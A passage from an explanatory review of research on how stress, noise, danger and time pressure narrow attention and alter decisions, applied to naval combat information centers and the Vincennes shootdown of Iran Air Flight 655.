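Another problem is that if people perform poorly at low arousal because they take in too many cues, drowsy people should be unusually aware of their surroundings, which seems unlikely. They probably do badly because they have not engaged with the task. The theory also implies that people concentrate best when they are most aroused, yet very agitated people are easily distracted. In 1967 the psychologist Paul Wachtel proposed an answer to the second problem. He compared attention to a beam of light, which has a width but can also roam. High arousal might make the beam both narrower and less steady. A captain could then look at many displays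 within a minute and still combine very few facts in any one judgment. The evidence that arousal narrows attention is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes attention roam is mostly clinical observation.

### Danger

Experimenters usually test for narrowing by giving people a central task, adding occasional signals off to the side, and then introducing a stressor. Attention has narrowed if people keep up the central task but miss more of the side signals, whereas if they get worse at both, the stressor has impaired them generally.

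In 1971, Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested whether perceived danger narrows attention. They shut volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe that the pressure was rising to that of a 60-foot dive, though it never changed. These volunteers had faster heartbeats and reported more anxiety than a group outside the chamber. They did as well as the other group on a visual task in the center of their view but detected fewer lights at the edge. Pressure could not have caused the difference, so fear was the likely cause, although sitting in a sealed chamber may have been distracting for other reasons.

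Researchers also studied divers, because diving allows measurement in a dangerous place. Baddeley (1966), in *Influence of Depth on Manual Dexterity of Free Divers*, gave twelve divers a manual dexterity test. They took 28% longer at 10 feet than on the surface, and 49% longer at 100 feet. An earlier study in a pressure chamber had found an impairment of only 7.9% at a simulated 100 feet. Fear of the open sea could explain the gap, although most of it was already present at 10 feet, where a diver can surface in seconds. Going from 10 feet to 100 added only about 16% to the time.

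In *Task Performance Underwater*, Hancock and Milner (1986) reviewed the open-ocean studies and questioned whether anxiety was the main cause of such losses. They thought the underwater environment and the divers' skill had a strong influence. In any case, a dexterity test with no side task can't show whether attention narrowed.

In a 1972 review of performance in dangerous environments, Baddeley suggested that danger focuses people on whatever they consider most important. If that is the task, they may do it better, but if they are mainly concerned with staying alive, they do it worse. People who face the same danger repeatedly also learn to control their anxiety. For a captain under attack, the approaching contact is part of both the task and the danger. On Baddeley's account, the captain would probably watch that contact closely, but the account doesn't specify which facts about it the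 captain will take in.

### Noise

The best-known experiments on noise are Robert Hockey's, from 1970. Volunteers kept a pointer on a moving target while watching for lamps to light up at various positions around it. They heard noise at either 70 decibels or 100 decibels, the latter about as loud as a power tool. In the louder noise they kept up the tracking and the detection of central lamps but missed more of the outer ones. Lack of sleep instead weakened the preference for central lamps, which fits the idea that arousal causes the narrowing.

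Hockey then showed that people neglected the outer lamps because they were less likely to detect a signal there, rather than because of the lamps' position. The lower chance of detecting a signal made those lamps seem less worth watching.

In 1978, however, P. M. Forster and A. T. Grierson reported that they could not reproduce the noise effect, and Hockey replied that differences in procedure mattered. If changing the details of a laboratory task can remove the effect, noise of the same loudness may not narrow attention in every CIC.

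### Whether stress helps people ignore distractions

In the Stroop task, people see the name of one color printed in another, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink color. The written word makes this harder. Eran Chajut and Daniel Algom reported in 2003 that the word interfered less when people were under stress, meaning that stress had sharpened their selective attention.

Chajut and Algom tested Easterbrook's kind of explanation against one based on limited mental capacity. The capacity explanation predicts that the word in a Stroop task will interfere more under stress, because stress uses up the effort needed to ignore it. They found that it interfered less, which favors Easterbrook. Their account differs from a simple narrowing of the area people attend to, though, because the word and the ink are in the same place. People must have selected by relevance rather than location.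 The Stroop task also has only one relevant attribute, so it can show the benefit in Easterbrook's theory, when stress shuts out irrelevant cues, but not the later harm, when stress shuts out useful ones.

Experiments from the 1960s had already found that loud noise helped people with the Stroop task. B. Kent Houston and Thomas Jones suggested a different reason for this: people struggling to ignore noise are already in the habit of suppressing things. That would be an effect of noise, not of stress in general. Houston also found that noise slowed people down when they named the colors of neutral symbols, where they had nothing to suppress.

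Donald Broadbent's results, published in 1971, suggest the opposite. He briefly showed people pairs of words, one in heavy print and one in faint print. Intense noise slightly helped them read the heavy word but made it significantly harder to read the faint one when the heavy one was beside it. In another experiment, noise made people worse at picking out digits of one color from a mixed display but slightly better when they could report any digits they liked.

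These findings are compatible if stress makes people more selective but less precise about what they select. Someone under stress can follow an easy rule, such as ignoring one obvious attribute, but does worse when the relevant item is faint and a stronger one competes with it. A supervisor often faces the second situation, with a small number on a screen competing with a loud voice. Broadbent also found that people watching for occasional signals in noise were more likely to be either very sure or very unsure of their answers. If the same happens in a CIC, a supervisor could hear a doubtful reading reported as a definite one.

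### What decides which cue survives

A task's position in the field of view has some influence on how much attention it gets, but its importance can matter more. In 1952 Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin raised the pay for both a central tracking task and a side task. People got better at tracking and worse at noticing the side signals, apparently because they treated tracking as the main job. *Cognitive tunneling* reports an experiment that instead put the main task at the edge of the view. High-school volunteers did it alone or in front of an audience that was evaluating them. The results partially supported the prediction that they could keep up the task under stress despite its position.

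If stress narrows attention to the information that seems most important, then what a supervisor already believes about a contact affects which evidence they notice. Someone who expects an attack needs range, speed and course to know when to fire. The time of a scheduled flight, or the absence of radar emissions, matters mainly to someone who still doubts that the contact is hostile. A supervisor who expects an attack would therefore overlook evidence that could clear the contact, while still noticing what they need to shoot it down. The same process could make a supervisor miss an attack by a contact that looked harmless.

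A supervisor's console might have a main picture, a small numerical readout and a headset carrying several voice circuits. The accounts differ on which of these the supervisor would stop monitoring first as attention narrows.

| What decides | Likely to fail first | Likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the view | The numerical readout, if it is away from the main picture | The main picture (no prediction for voices) |
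| Importance and past usefulness | A source that has recently brought little news, such as a routine voice circuit | Whatever the supervisor normally relies on, even a small readout |
| Expected danger | Voice reports about contacts that seem harmless, or that suggest a feared contact is harmless | The range, speed and course of the feared contact, wherever they appear |
| Limited mental capacity | The readout, because the supervisor has to remember and compare numbers | Bright symbols and loud voices |

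These are inferences from laboratory work, not results from real consoles. The captain's focus on the gunboats during the Vincennes incident fits nearly all of them. His air-warfare officer's lapse is more informative, because the readout was so close that its position explains little. The officer's trust in the petty officers fits the explanation based on importance and also the one based on limited capacity, since listening to a spoken summary takes less work than comparing numbers.

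### Alarms and voices that nobody takes in

People also miss things they hear through a headset. eCampusOntario's *Failures of Awareness* describes experiments in which volunteers hear a different voice in each ear and repeat aloud everything one of them says. They don't notice if the other speaker switches languages or starts talking nonsense, and they notice their own name in the ignored ear only about a third of the time. A busy captain may therefore not notice being called by name on a second circuit.

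A demanding visual task can also keep people from noticing a simple sound. In a 2011 experiment by James Macdonald and Nilli Lavie, people judged a cross on a screen while a brief tone played through their headphones. When the visual judgment was hard, up to 79% failed to notice the tone, significantly more than when it was easy. In a 2014 flight simulator study by Frédéric Dehais and colleagues, some pilots busy with a difficult landing failed to notice a landing gear alarm.

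High workload is enough to explain these lapses, even without fear. Turning up an alarm should help when noise drowns it out, but it may help much less when the person's attention is elsewhere.

### Errors in the simulated CIC

After the Vincennes incident, the Navy began a research program on tactical decisions under stress and built a laboratory with six consoles to imitate the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes pilot sessions there with ten teams. Each team worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, which varied in the number of contacts and in how ambiguous they were. Most of the scenarios involved aircraft or ships of uncertain intent that ignored warnings.

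An expert observed each team and noted its errors, nearly 150 in all. The most common error was losing track of the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. In 21 cases nobody acted on a communication within the team, and in 15 a team was slow to detect or respond to an important contact. In one scenario, crew members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant an aircraft that had been declared hostile.

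The tally doesn't show how much workload or ambiguity contributed. It covers five scenarios, but each team did only three, so a high total for one scenario may partly reflect how many teams ran it. The supporting crews also differed greatly in skill, and some hindered experienced captains by passing information late. For the later experiments, Hutchins and Kowalski planned to fill the supporting positions with people they had trained themselves.

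Hutchins and colleagues report the main baseline experiment, in which six pairs of officers worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each pair was made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts of interest among many others. The researchers counted an error as serious if it might lead to loss of life or significant political embarrassment. The number of serious errors averaged 14 and ranged from 9 to 22. On average, the officers carried out only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

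Most of the experienced officers' errors were omissions, such as taking no defensive measures when an approaching aircraft was close enough to fire. Officers forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, confused one contact with another, or reported that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching. They also sent warnings to aircraft still in their own country's airspace. They engaged an aircraft wrongly in only two cases, because they skipped identification or warnings beforehand. Those aircraft were Mirage fighters and may have been legitimate targets.

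The researchers attributed many of the omissions to limited attention and memory. The consoles then in use showed only the latest figures, so an officer checking three or four contacts a minute could tell that one at 10,000 feet was descending rapidly only by remembering that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, gives a similar explanation for overlooked contacts: there were too many ambiguous ones and too little time.

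That is a good explanation but not evidence of narrowing, because an officer who never looked at the altitude would make the same error as one who looked and forgot it. The published results also don't include a calmer version of the same scenarios, so they can't show how many errors came from stress. They do show that experienced officers made many serious errors in a simulator where nobody could get hurt.

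### Where people look on working displays

Military reviews tend to present narrowing as an established fact. Kavanagh lists screening out peripheral stimuli among the likely effects of stress, citing Easterbrook, Janis and Mann, and Staw and colleagues. All three works are mainly theoretical and draw on other people's research, and none includes tests of people at a weapons console.

Eye tracking is a more direct test. During the Navy program, Kelly and Moore used a head-mounted tracker on commanding officers and tactical action officers in the simulated CIC. They described their results as preliminary and were mainly interested in whether the method could help evaluate displays.

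In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tracked the gaze of 25 volunteers, mostly students with some military training, in a realistic command center. Each volunteer protected a convoy by supervising three simulated drones across four large screens. In one of two sessions, the system displayed a visual cue if the volunteer did not look at a critical change within three seconds.

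Even without the cues, and with no threat or loud noise, the volunteers looked at the main map display very unevenly. In a typical session they spent about 98 seconds looking at the mission timeline, 19 at the bar showing the convoy's condition, 6 at the written messages and 4 at the status of the communication links. Uneven looking can be sensible when some sources carry more information than others, so a record showing that a supervisor hardly glanced at a readout would not demonstrate that attention had narrowed.

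Volunteers scored higher overall with the cues, but the improvement was clear only among those who had already done a session without them, so practice may account for part of it. Most volunteers said afterward that they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues did not vary threat or noise, so their results show where people look under a heavy flow of information but not how stress changes where they look. To find that out, researchers would have to track the same officers through comparable scenarios with and without a stressor, and check whether they stopped looking at sources they needed.

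## How people decide differently when time is short

When time is short, even a calm supervisor who notices everything on the displays may not be able to consider it all, and what they leave out can change their decision. Most of the evidence on how people leave information out comes from experiments in which volunteers choose between gambles under a time limit.

### Three methods of deciding

Someone who weighs every cue scores each option on each cue, multiplies each score by the cue's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. A strength on one cue can then make up for a weakness on another. Someone who decides by the most important cue picks the option that does best on it, and looks at another cue only to break a tie. People can also eliminate options by setting a minimum for each cue. They drop every option that falls short on the most important cue,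 then move on to the next cue until one option is left.

These methods can lead to different choices from the same facts. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) gives an example with three job candidates. Candidate A has the highest weighted total, with 112 points against 93 for B and 67 for C, and also the most experience, which is the most important criterion. But elimination selects B, because C has too little experience and A's leadership score of 6 is one point below the minimum.

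### How people respond to a deadline

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, had 16 students use a computer to choose one gamble from each set of four. Each gamble had four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and the students knew they would play one of their choices for real money. Boxes on the screen hid the payoffs and probabilities, and a box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the computer could record what each student read, in what order and for how long. Half of the 40 problems had no time limit. On the other half, students had 15 seconds, whereas pilot volunteers with no limit had taken about 50.

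With the deadline, the students worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67. They also used less of the information, opening about 17 boxes instead of 35, and devoted slightly more of their time to the most likely payoff. They seemed to change their method too. They more often compared several gambles on one feature before moving on, as people do when they eliminate options or decide by the most important cue. The evidence for this change is weaker because its main measure just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

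In another experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They also sped up and seemed to focus more on the most likely payoff, but they did not change their method. Payne and colleagues therefore suggested that people first work faster, then use less of the information, and change their method only if that is not enough. This order is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small groups, and nobody watched the same person go through all three responses as a deadline tightened.

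*Inferences under time pressure* (2008) offers firmer evidence that people change their method. In its experiments, a rule based on the most important cue best predicted people's answers under high time pressure, while a weighted sum of all the cues best predicted them under low time pressure. The result was the same whether the experimenters set a time limit or put slow people at a disadvantage.

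### When a simple rule beats an unfinished comparison

Payne and colleagues also ran a computer simulation to test how accurate each method would be if time ran out. They measured time in basic mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and stopped each method after 150, 100 or 50 steps. If a method had not finished, the program took the best option so far or picked at random among those not yet ruled out. A score of 1 meant a choice as good as weighing every cue with unlimited time, and 0 meant a choice no better than chance.

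With only 50 steps, weighing every cue scored between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the type of problem. Elimination scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and deciding by the most important cue between 0.47 and 0.60. With 100 steps, weighing every cue scored about 0.8. Deciding by the most important cue scored 0.90 when the cues differed widely in importance, but only about 0.7 when they were similar in importance.

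Comparing every option in full works badly under a tight time limit because time runs out after the first few options. Suppose a supervisor has one minute to find the most dangerous of four aircraft, and there are six facts to check about each, at ten seconds per fact. Checking all six facts about the first aircraft would take the whole minute. Checking only the course of all four would take 40 seconds and might reveal the most dangerous one.

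This advantage mostly disappears when there is only one contact to identify. A supervisor who runs out of time before finishing the comparison has at least been looking at the right aircraft, and the decision depends on which facts they had time to read.

### Six cues and twenty seconds

In an invented example, a supervisor has 20 seconds to classify an unknown aircraft using six cues, each of which takes ten seconds to check. A cue scores positive points if it suggests that the aircraft is hostile and negative points if it suggests that the aircraft is harmless.

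| Cue, most important first | What a check would show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Straight toward the ship | +8 |
| Radio | No answer to warnings | +7 |
| Height | Climbing steadily | −6 |
| Transponder | Civilian code only | −5 |
| Airline schedule | Fits a flight that left late | −4 |
| Radar emissions | None | −3 |

All six cues together give a score of −3, so the aircraft is probably harmless. But the supervisor has time to check only course and radio, which together give +15. Both suggest an attack, so the supervisor has no sign that the other four cues would change the answer.

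Working somewhat faster would not change the supervisor's verdict. At five seconds a cue, the supervisor could read four cues, and the total would still be +4. The supervisor would have to work at three times the original speed to read all six and reach the opposite verdict.

Changing how the supervisor decides doesn't help either. A supervisor who relies only on the most important cue would judge the aircraft hostile after ten seconds, although this leaves ten seconds for another radio call. A supervisor who instead eliminates possible identities might start with a patrol aircraft, an airliner and an attacker. The supervisor can rule out a patrol aircraft because it would not fly straight at the ship. If the supervisor also assumes that an airliner would answer the radio, only the attacker is left.

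The example is deliberately awkward. When the two most important cues agree, the other four overturn them only if all four point the other way, which happens in one of 16 possible combinations. When the top two conflict, the other four overturn the decision based on those two in seven of the 16. A supervisor who has time to check only two cues therefore has more reason to doubt the decision when they conflict.

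But those combinations are not equally likely in practice. Signs that an aircraft is harmless tend to occur together, because an airliner usually climbs after takeoff, sends a civilian code, follows a schedule and carries no fighter radar. An ordinary airliner would produce the one pattern that overturns the verdict if it flew toward a warship without answering, as Flight 655 did.

### Evidence that builds toward a boundary

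Much evidence is noisy and arrives gradually, as when an operator watches a contact for several seconds to see whether it is turning. Psychologists describe such decisions with evidence accumulation models, the best known of which is the drift diffusion model. In this model, a running total of evidence starts between two boundaries, one for "hostile" and one for "harmless." Each moment adds evidence that is partly random but points the right way on average. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer.

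If the total starts midway between the boundaries, the chance of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + e^(va/s²)), where v is the average strength of the evidence per second, a is the distance between the boundaries, and s is the size of the random part. A person facing a deadline can bring the boundaries closer together and settle for less evidence. Answers then come sooner, but random fluctuations more often carry the total to the wrong boundary.

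The table shows results for invented settings (v = 1, s = 1, a = 3) and for three different changes to them. Each change makes the person call 18% of harmless contacts hostile.

| Change | Harmless contacts called hostile | Hostile contacts called harmless | Average time to decide (no change = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 100 |
| Boundaries half as far apart | 18% | 18% | 35 |
| Evidence half as strong | 18% | 18% | 140 |
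| Total starts nearer "hostile" | 18% | 1% | 118 for harmless contacts, 60 for hostile ones |

An investigator can't tell these changes apart from one mistaken engagement. They would need data on many decisions by the same crew, about both hostile and harmless contacts, including how long each decision took. All three changes are plausible on the Vincennes. The crew had only minutes, some of their evidence was poor, and the intelligence warnings and the standing label "unknown assumed enemy" could have moved the starting point toward "hostile" before the aircraft took off.

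Gambling experiments show that people can easily misread the effects of a deadline. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) gave 43 people either 30 seconds or 2 seconds to choose between two gambles. Participants took the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the long limit and 40% with the short one. The statistical analysis attributed the increase to less consistent choices rather than a greater appetite for risk. Random mistakes push the rate toward 50%, so if people usually avoid the riskier gamble, mistakes will make them take it more often.

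Another experiment, with 60 people, included pairs of gambles in which one was plainly better. Time pressure raised the rate at which people chose the worse gamble from 3% to 10% when it was the risky one, and from 17% to 22% when it was the safe one. By the same reasoning, a crew that usually holds fire at harmless contacts would fire at more of them under time pressure, even if it had become no more aggressive. It would also miss more real attacks.

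Olschewski and Rieskamp found only a modest shift to simple rules under time pressure. The estimated share of people using one rose from 4% to 23% in the experiment with the two-second limit, and from 21% to 38% in the other experiment, where the increase was not statistically clear. Most people apparently still weighed everything, but less reliably. The gambles involved only a few numbers, all visible at once, so participants may have had less reason to switch than someone who has to look up each fact.

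### Threat without a deadline

Kavanagh lists time pressure and danger together as stressors that produce similar bodily responses, but their effects on a decision may differ. A deadline forces people to leave things out, while a threat can make them stop searching early even when they have time to continue. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan found that students who expected electric shocks often answered before they had looked at every option, although they had no time limit.

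*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), the broadest analysis of how acute stress affects thinking, pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Stress reduced working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, by 0.20 standard deviations, so the average stressed person did about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. Stress also reduced the ability to switch between rules by 0.30 and the ability to ignore distracting information by 0.21. But it improved people's ability to stop a habitual or prepared response, by 0.30.

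The working-memory result is the best supported, with 34 studies. The loss was 0.30 on tasks that stretched memory to its limits and close to zero on easier ones. A supervisor who has to remember and combine six cues would therefore probably be impaired more than one who acts on a single cue.

The other results are less certain. Only six studies measured flexibility, and a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found a brief improvement. The pooled result on distraction also conflicts with Chajut and Algom's finding that stress helped people ignore the word in a Stroop task, although their study was part of the pool. The gain in stopping a response could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.57, and it depends on how one sorts the tasks. In a commentary on the analysis, Dang (2017) argued that many of the tasks belonged in other categories and classified repeating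 back a list, for example, as a test of memory. In *Response*, Shields (2017) replied that the sorting followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support in the literature.

In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 data sets on decisions under uncertainty. Overall, stressed people made somewhat riskier and less advantageous choices, by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where seeking rewards and taking risks is a disadvantage, and practically zero (0.01) in the others. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarizes two explanations they considered. Stress may make immediate, large rewards more attractive, or it may make people choose unsystematically, without considering all the options. Under stress, as under deadlines, careless choices can look like a taste for risk in a task where a careful player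 would avoid risk.

Later work has not settled the matter. The experiment in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* found that stressed people neglected long-term rewards. But *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, which pooled 11 studies, found no reliable change in how strongly people prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* also describes conflicting findings on whether stress affects men and women differently.

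These average effects are modest, but Shields and colleagues found that more severe stressors did more harm to working memory. Their most severe category included an hour as a mock prisoner of war.

### Is a change of method a failure of judgment?

Payne and colleagues regarded changing method as a sensible adaptation. In their experiment with the 15-second limit, the students scored 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it on the first 20 problems, but did equally well with and without it on the last 20. A simple method may lose little accuracy even when there is plenty of time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, simulated a rule that checks cues in order of usefulness and stops at the first one that separates two options. The rule was at least as accurate as methods that used all the cues when judging which of two German cities was larger.

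A supervisor with 20 seconds to decide can check only two cues if each check takes ten seconds, so relying on two cues does not by itself make an approval careless. Critics of the decision would have to show that the supervisor chose the wrong cues or underestimated the time available.

Choosing the right cues requires knowing how much weight each one deserves. In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, the program had the correct weights, but the Vincennes crew gave too much weight to the unanswered radio warnings. In the invented example, if silence on the radio deserved 2 points instead of 7, it would fall to the bottom of the list. The supervisor would then check height after course, find the aircraft climbing, and see that the evidence conflicted.

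People also adapt badly when their goals conflict. In the experiments in *When time is money* (1996), delay reduced the payoff, and people told to emphasize accuracy earned less than people told to save effort. A supervisor faces a similar conflict, since both mistakes and delays can kill people. Wrongly approving an attack may also do far more or less harm than wrongly refusing one, and average accuracy does not reflect that difference. A rule that is right slightly more often could still be worse if most of its errors are shooting down airliners.

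A shortcut makes sense only if the deadline is real. A supervisor can sometimes gain more time to decide by turning the ship away or waiting. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, which gave him enough time for about nine more ten-second checks.

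## Settling too early on the belief that a contact is hostile

Extra seconds help a supervisor only if the crew is still trying to work out whether the contact is hostile. People often reach a conclusion before a deadline forces them to, and then give later information too little weight. One explanation is the need for closure, which is the wish for a definite answer.

### Seizing and freezing

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) proposes that people with a strong need for closure want an answer soon and want to keep it, so they "seize" on early information that promises one, then "freeze" on it and resist new information. According to Kruglanski's *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004), seizing changes to freezing when a belief becomes firm. These people are easier to persuade than others before that point and harder to persuade after it. If a crew has a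 strong need for closure, the first person to say what an unknown contact is could have a great deal of influence, and anyone who disagreed later could have very little.

Some people have a stronger need for closure than others, but it also varies with circumstances. Deadlines raise it because an answer lets people act in time. Noise, fatigue and dull work raise it because they make further thinking unpleasant. Fear of a costly mistake and having to justify the decision afterward lower it. A captain with an unknown aircraft approaching faces a deadline in a noisy room, but also has a strong reason to fear killing strangers by mistake. The theory doesn't specify which influence is stronger, so it isn't enough to predict whether a particular captain will settle early. Asking the captain afterward may not help, because Kruglanski believes that these motives work outside awareness. People who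 stop early and people who deliberate for a long time may both feel that they considered about the right amount.

The need for closure is a wish for any firm answer, even an unpleasant one. *Motivated Thinking* calls such motives nondirectional, in contrast to the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kruglanski describes an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers that they had a certain enzyme, which the researchers had made up. Volunteers who believed the enzyme was unhealthy thought of more things in their recent lives that might have spoiled the test than those who believed it was healthy. Most crews presumably do not want to be under attack, so by analogy we would expect them to look for reasons to doubt that a contact is hostile. The need for closure could explain why a crew instead concludes that the contact is hostile, since even an alarming answer ends the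 uncertainty.

### Experiments with deadlines, noise and threat

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. One experiment measured the primacy effect, in which early information outweighs equally relevant later information. Researchers test for it by giving people favorable and unfavorable facts about someone, in one order or the other, and measuring how far their overall impression leans toward the facts they saw first. The effect was stronger under time pressure and weaker when participants expected to account for their judgments.

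Another of the experiments tested anchoring, the tendency to start from a number that comes to mind and adjust it too little. Participants compared the chance of a single event with the chance of several events all happening, such as drawing a red marble several times in a row. People usually start from the chance of drawing one red marble and don't lower it enough. This error was larger under time pressure and smaller when participants had to justify their answers.

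*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, a 1985 follow-up, is closer to a supervisor's situation in one respect, because it varied how much a mistake would harm the person being judged. The primacy effect was weaker when the potential harm was greater, as the researchers had predicted. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found a stronger primacy effect in students who had just sat a long final exam.

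Kruglanski's summary of this work gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it cannot be used to estimate how many more mistakes a deadline would cause in a CIC. Kruglanski or his collaborators also ran most of the experiments. Forming an impression of a stranger is only loosely similar to identifying an aircraft.

The best test of the two stages is an experiment that Kruglanski, Webster and Klem published in 1993. Volunteers acted as jurors in a civil suit, and half of them read a legal analysis that gave them a firm opinion. Each then discussed the case with a partner, who was working for the experimenters and always took the opposite side. In some sessions, a noisy computer printer ran in the room. Volunteers who had not read the analysis gave in more easily and argued for less time in the noisy room than in the quiet one, while those who had read it were harder to persuade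 when there was noise.

The noise may have reduced the volunteers' ability to think, though, rather than their willingness. Someone who cannot think clearly may fall back on whatever opinion is available, which would be the partner's for some volunteers and the lawyer's for others. This is less likely to be the full explanation because a second experiment found the same pattern when it used a questionnaire to measure each person's usual need for closure instead of using the printer. The effect of accountability also suggests that motivation matters, since having to account for a judgment gives people a reason to think harder but no extra ability.

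People with a high need for closure also tend to be more confident in their answers, apparently because they think of fewer alternatives. They may choose less useful checks. In a 1988 study by Kruglanski and Ofra Mayseless, participants had to find out whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure preferred information about features typical of architects, such as creativity. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred information that would distinguish an architect from a painter, such as mathematical ability. A crew could make the same mistake by repeatedly confirming that a contact is flying toward the ship, which is typical of an attacker but may be equally true of an airliner.

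In Keinan's 1987 experiment with 101 participants, the threat of shocks led students to answer before they had seen every option. The threatened students also looked through the options less systematically than those under no threat. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

This looks like seizing, although the students may just have wanted to finish the session. The experiment did not test freezing, because the students were shown no contrary evidence after they answered. Laycock (2025) argues in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* that findings on threat and complex decisions conflict partly because experimenters have often used threats incidental to the decision. For a supervisor, the threat comes from the contact they are deciding about, and firing at it may be the quickest way to end the danger.

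### What people do with contrary evidence

Freezing can look much like confirmation bias, anchoring or scenario fulfillment, since all of them can leave a crew with the wrong belief. They differ in what happens when contrary evidence arrives, such as when a crew believes an aircraft is diving to attack and a display then shows it climbing.

| Explanation | What the crew does with the new reading | When this is most likely |
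|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Ignores it or gives it little thought | Under deadlines, noise or fatigue, whether the first answer was "hostile" or "harmless" |
| Confirmation bias | Notices the climb but counts it as support, perhaps as a pilot gaining height before an attack | When the evidence is ambiguous, even with plenty of time |
| Anchoring | Becomes less sure of an attack, but not by enough | When the first estimate was plausible but far from the truth |
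| Scenario fulfillment | Sees or reports a descent | When the crew strongly expects a descent and the reading is easy to mistake |

These concepts overlap. Kruglanski treats anchoring as a form of seizing and freezing, partly because time pressure makes anchoring worse. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare officer's failure to check the altitude fits freezing. The false report that the aircraft was descending fits scenario fulfillment, unless it was an ordinary misreading.

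Some of the best military evidence of confirmation bias comes from Martin Tolcott's studies of US Army intelligence analysts. His summary appears in Collyer (1992), in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. The analysts had to predict where an enemy would attack in a simulated battle. Their first estimates differed, and then they all received the same further information. They tended to become more confident in whichever location they had first chosen, and they overwhelmingly regarded the new information as confirming their choice.

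If there are only two possible locations, the same evidence can't make both more likely. With three, evidence against one could make the other two more likely, but no evidence could make all three more likely. At least some of the analysts must therefore have misread the evidence. Tolcott's summary does not mention deadlines or danger as causes, so the studies show that trained people can hold on to a first hypothesis without either. In another of the studies, analysts paid more attention to contrary evidence when they could choose which items to ask about than when someone else supplied the information. A supervisor who only listens to reports may therefore pay less attention to contrary evidence than one who asks questions.

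### When explaining away is reasonable

Officers sometimes explain away facts that don't fit their view of a contact, rather than ignoring them. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) analyzed interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which they had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. When no familiar pattern fitted, the officers built a story about what the contact had done so far and would do next if it was hostile. If a fact conflicted with the story, they added an assumption to reconcile the two.

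In one incident, an aircraft appeared at close range over the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, and headed for an American ship without answering warnings. After two miles it began to circle, and it gave off no radar signals. The tactical action officer thought it was a Libyan attacker with a broken radar, which would explain both the circling and the lack of signals. But an attacker with a broken radar would hardly circle in plain view. The captain thought it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, making a very poor attempt at the triangular pattern that identifies a returning friend. The captain was right, but had kept weapons ready in case the aircraft was hostile.

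Both of them were explaining away evidence, and Cohen and colleagues think this was unavoidable, because in many situations no story fits every fact. They compare each added assumption to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker's radar is broken one time in 20, and that a pilot with a broken radar would circle in plain view one time in 50. The hostile story then requires a coincidence of one in 1,000. If a friendly aircraft's radio is broken one time in 20, and its pilot then flies the triangle that badly one time in five, the friendly story requires a coincidence of one in 100. The evidence therefore favors a friendly aircraft by ten to one. A captain who had good reason beforehand to think a hostile aircraft ten times more likely than a friendly one would end up undecided.

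An assumption is also easier to defend if it leads to something the crew can check. An officer on an Aegis cruiser was watching a low aircraft that had come from the direction of Iran and did not answer transponder queries. Its slow speed was the only evidence against an attack. The officer wondered whether the pilot was searching for the ship by eye, but the course was straight. The Iranians might already have known where the ship was, but the aircraft was not flying directly toward it. The pilot might have been searching by radar, but the ship detected no radar signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which the officer could not rule out but found implausible. The officer held fire and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which sent a friendly reply.

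These accounts come from officers' memories, and both incidents ended well, so they are not evidence of how often officers reason this carefully. But they suggest that explaining away conflicting evidence is reasonable if the assumptions are plausible, the crew checks the ones it can, and the explanation is still more convincing than the alternatives, given everything the crew had to assume.

Some of Crowe's arguments about the Vincennes are weaker by this standard. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, he wrote that an attacker might send a civilian code and would probably prefer to fly in an airline corridor if that confused its target. An attacker could also have kept its radar off. Each point is fair, but if attackers do each of these things half the time, independently, and airliners always do them, seeing all three favors an airliner by eight to one. A pilot posing as an airliner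 would do all three together, so if half of all attackers used this disguise, the three signs would favor an airliner by only about two to one.

### Four reports or one report four times

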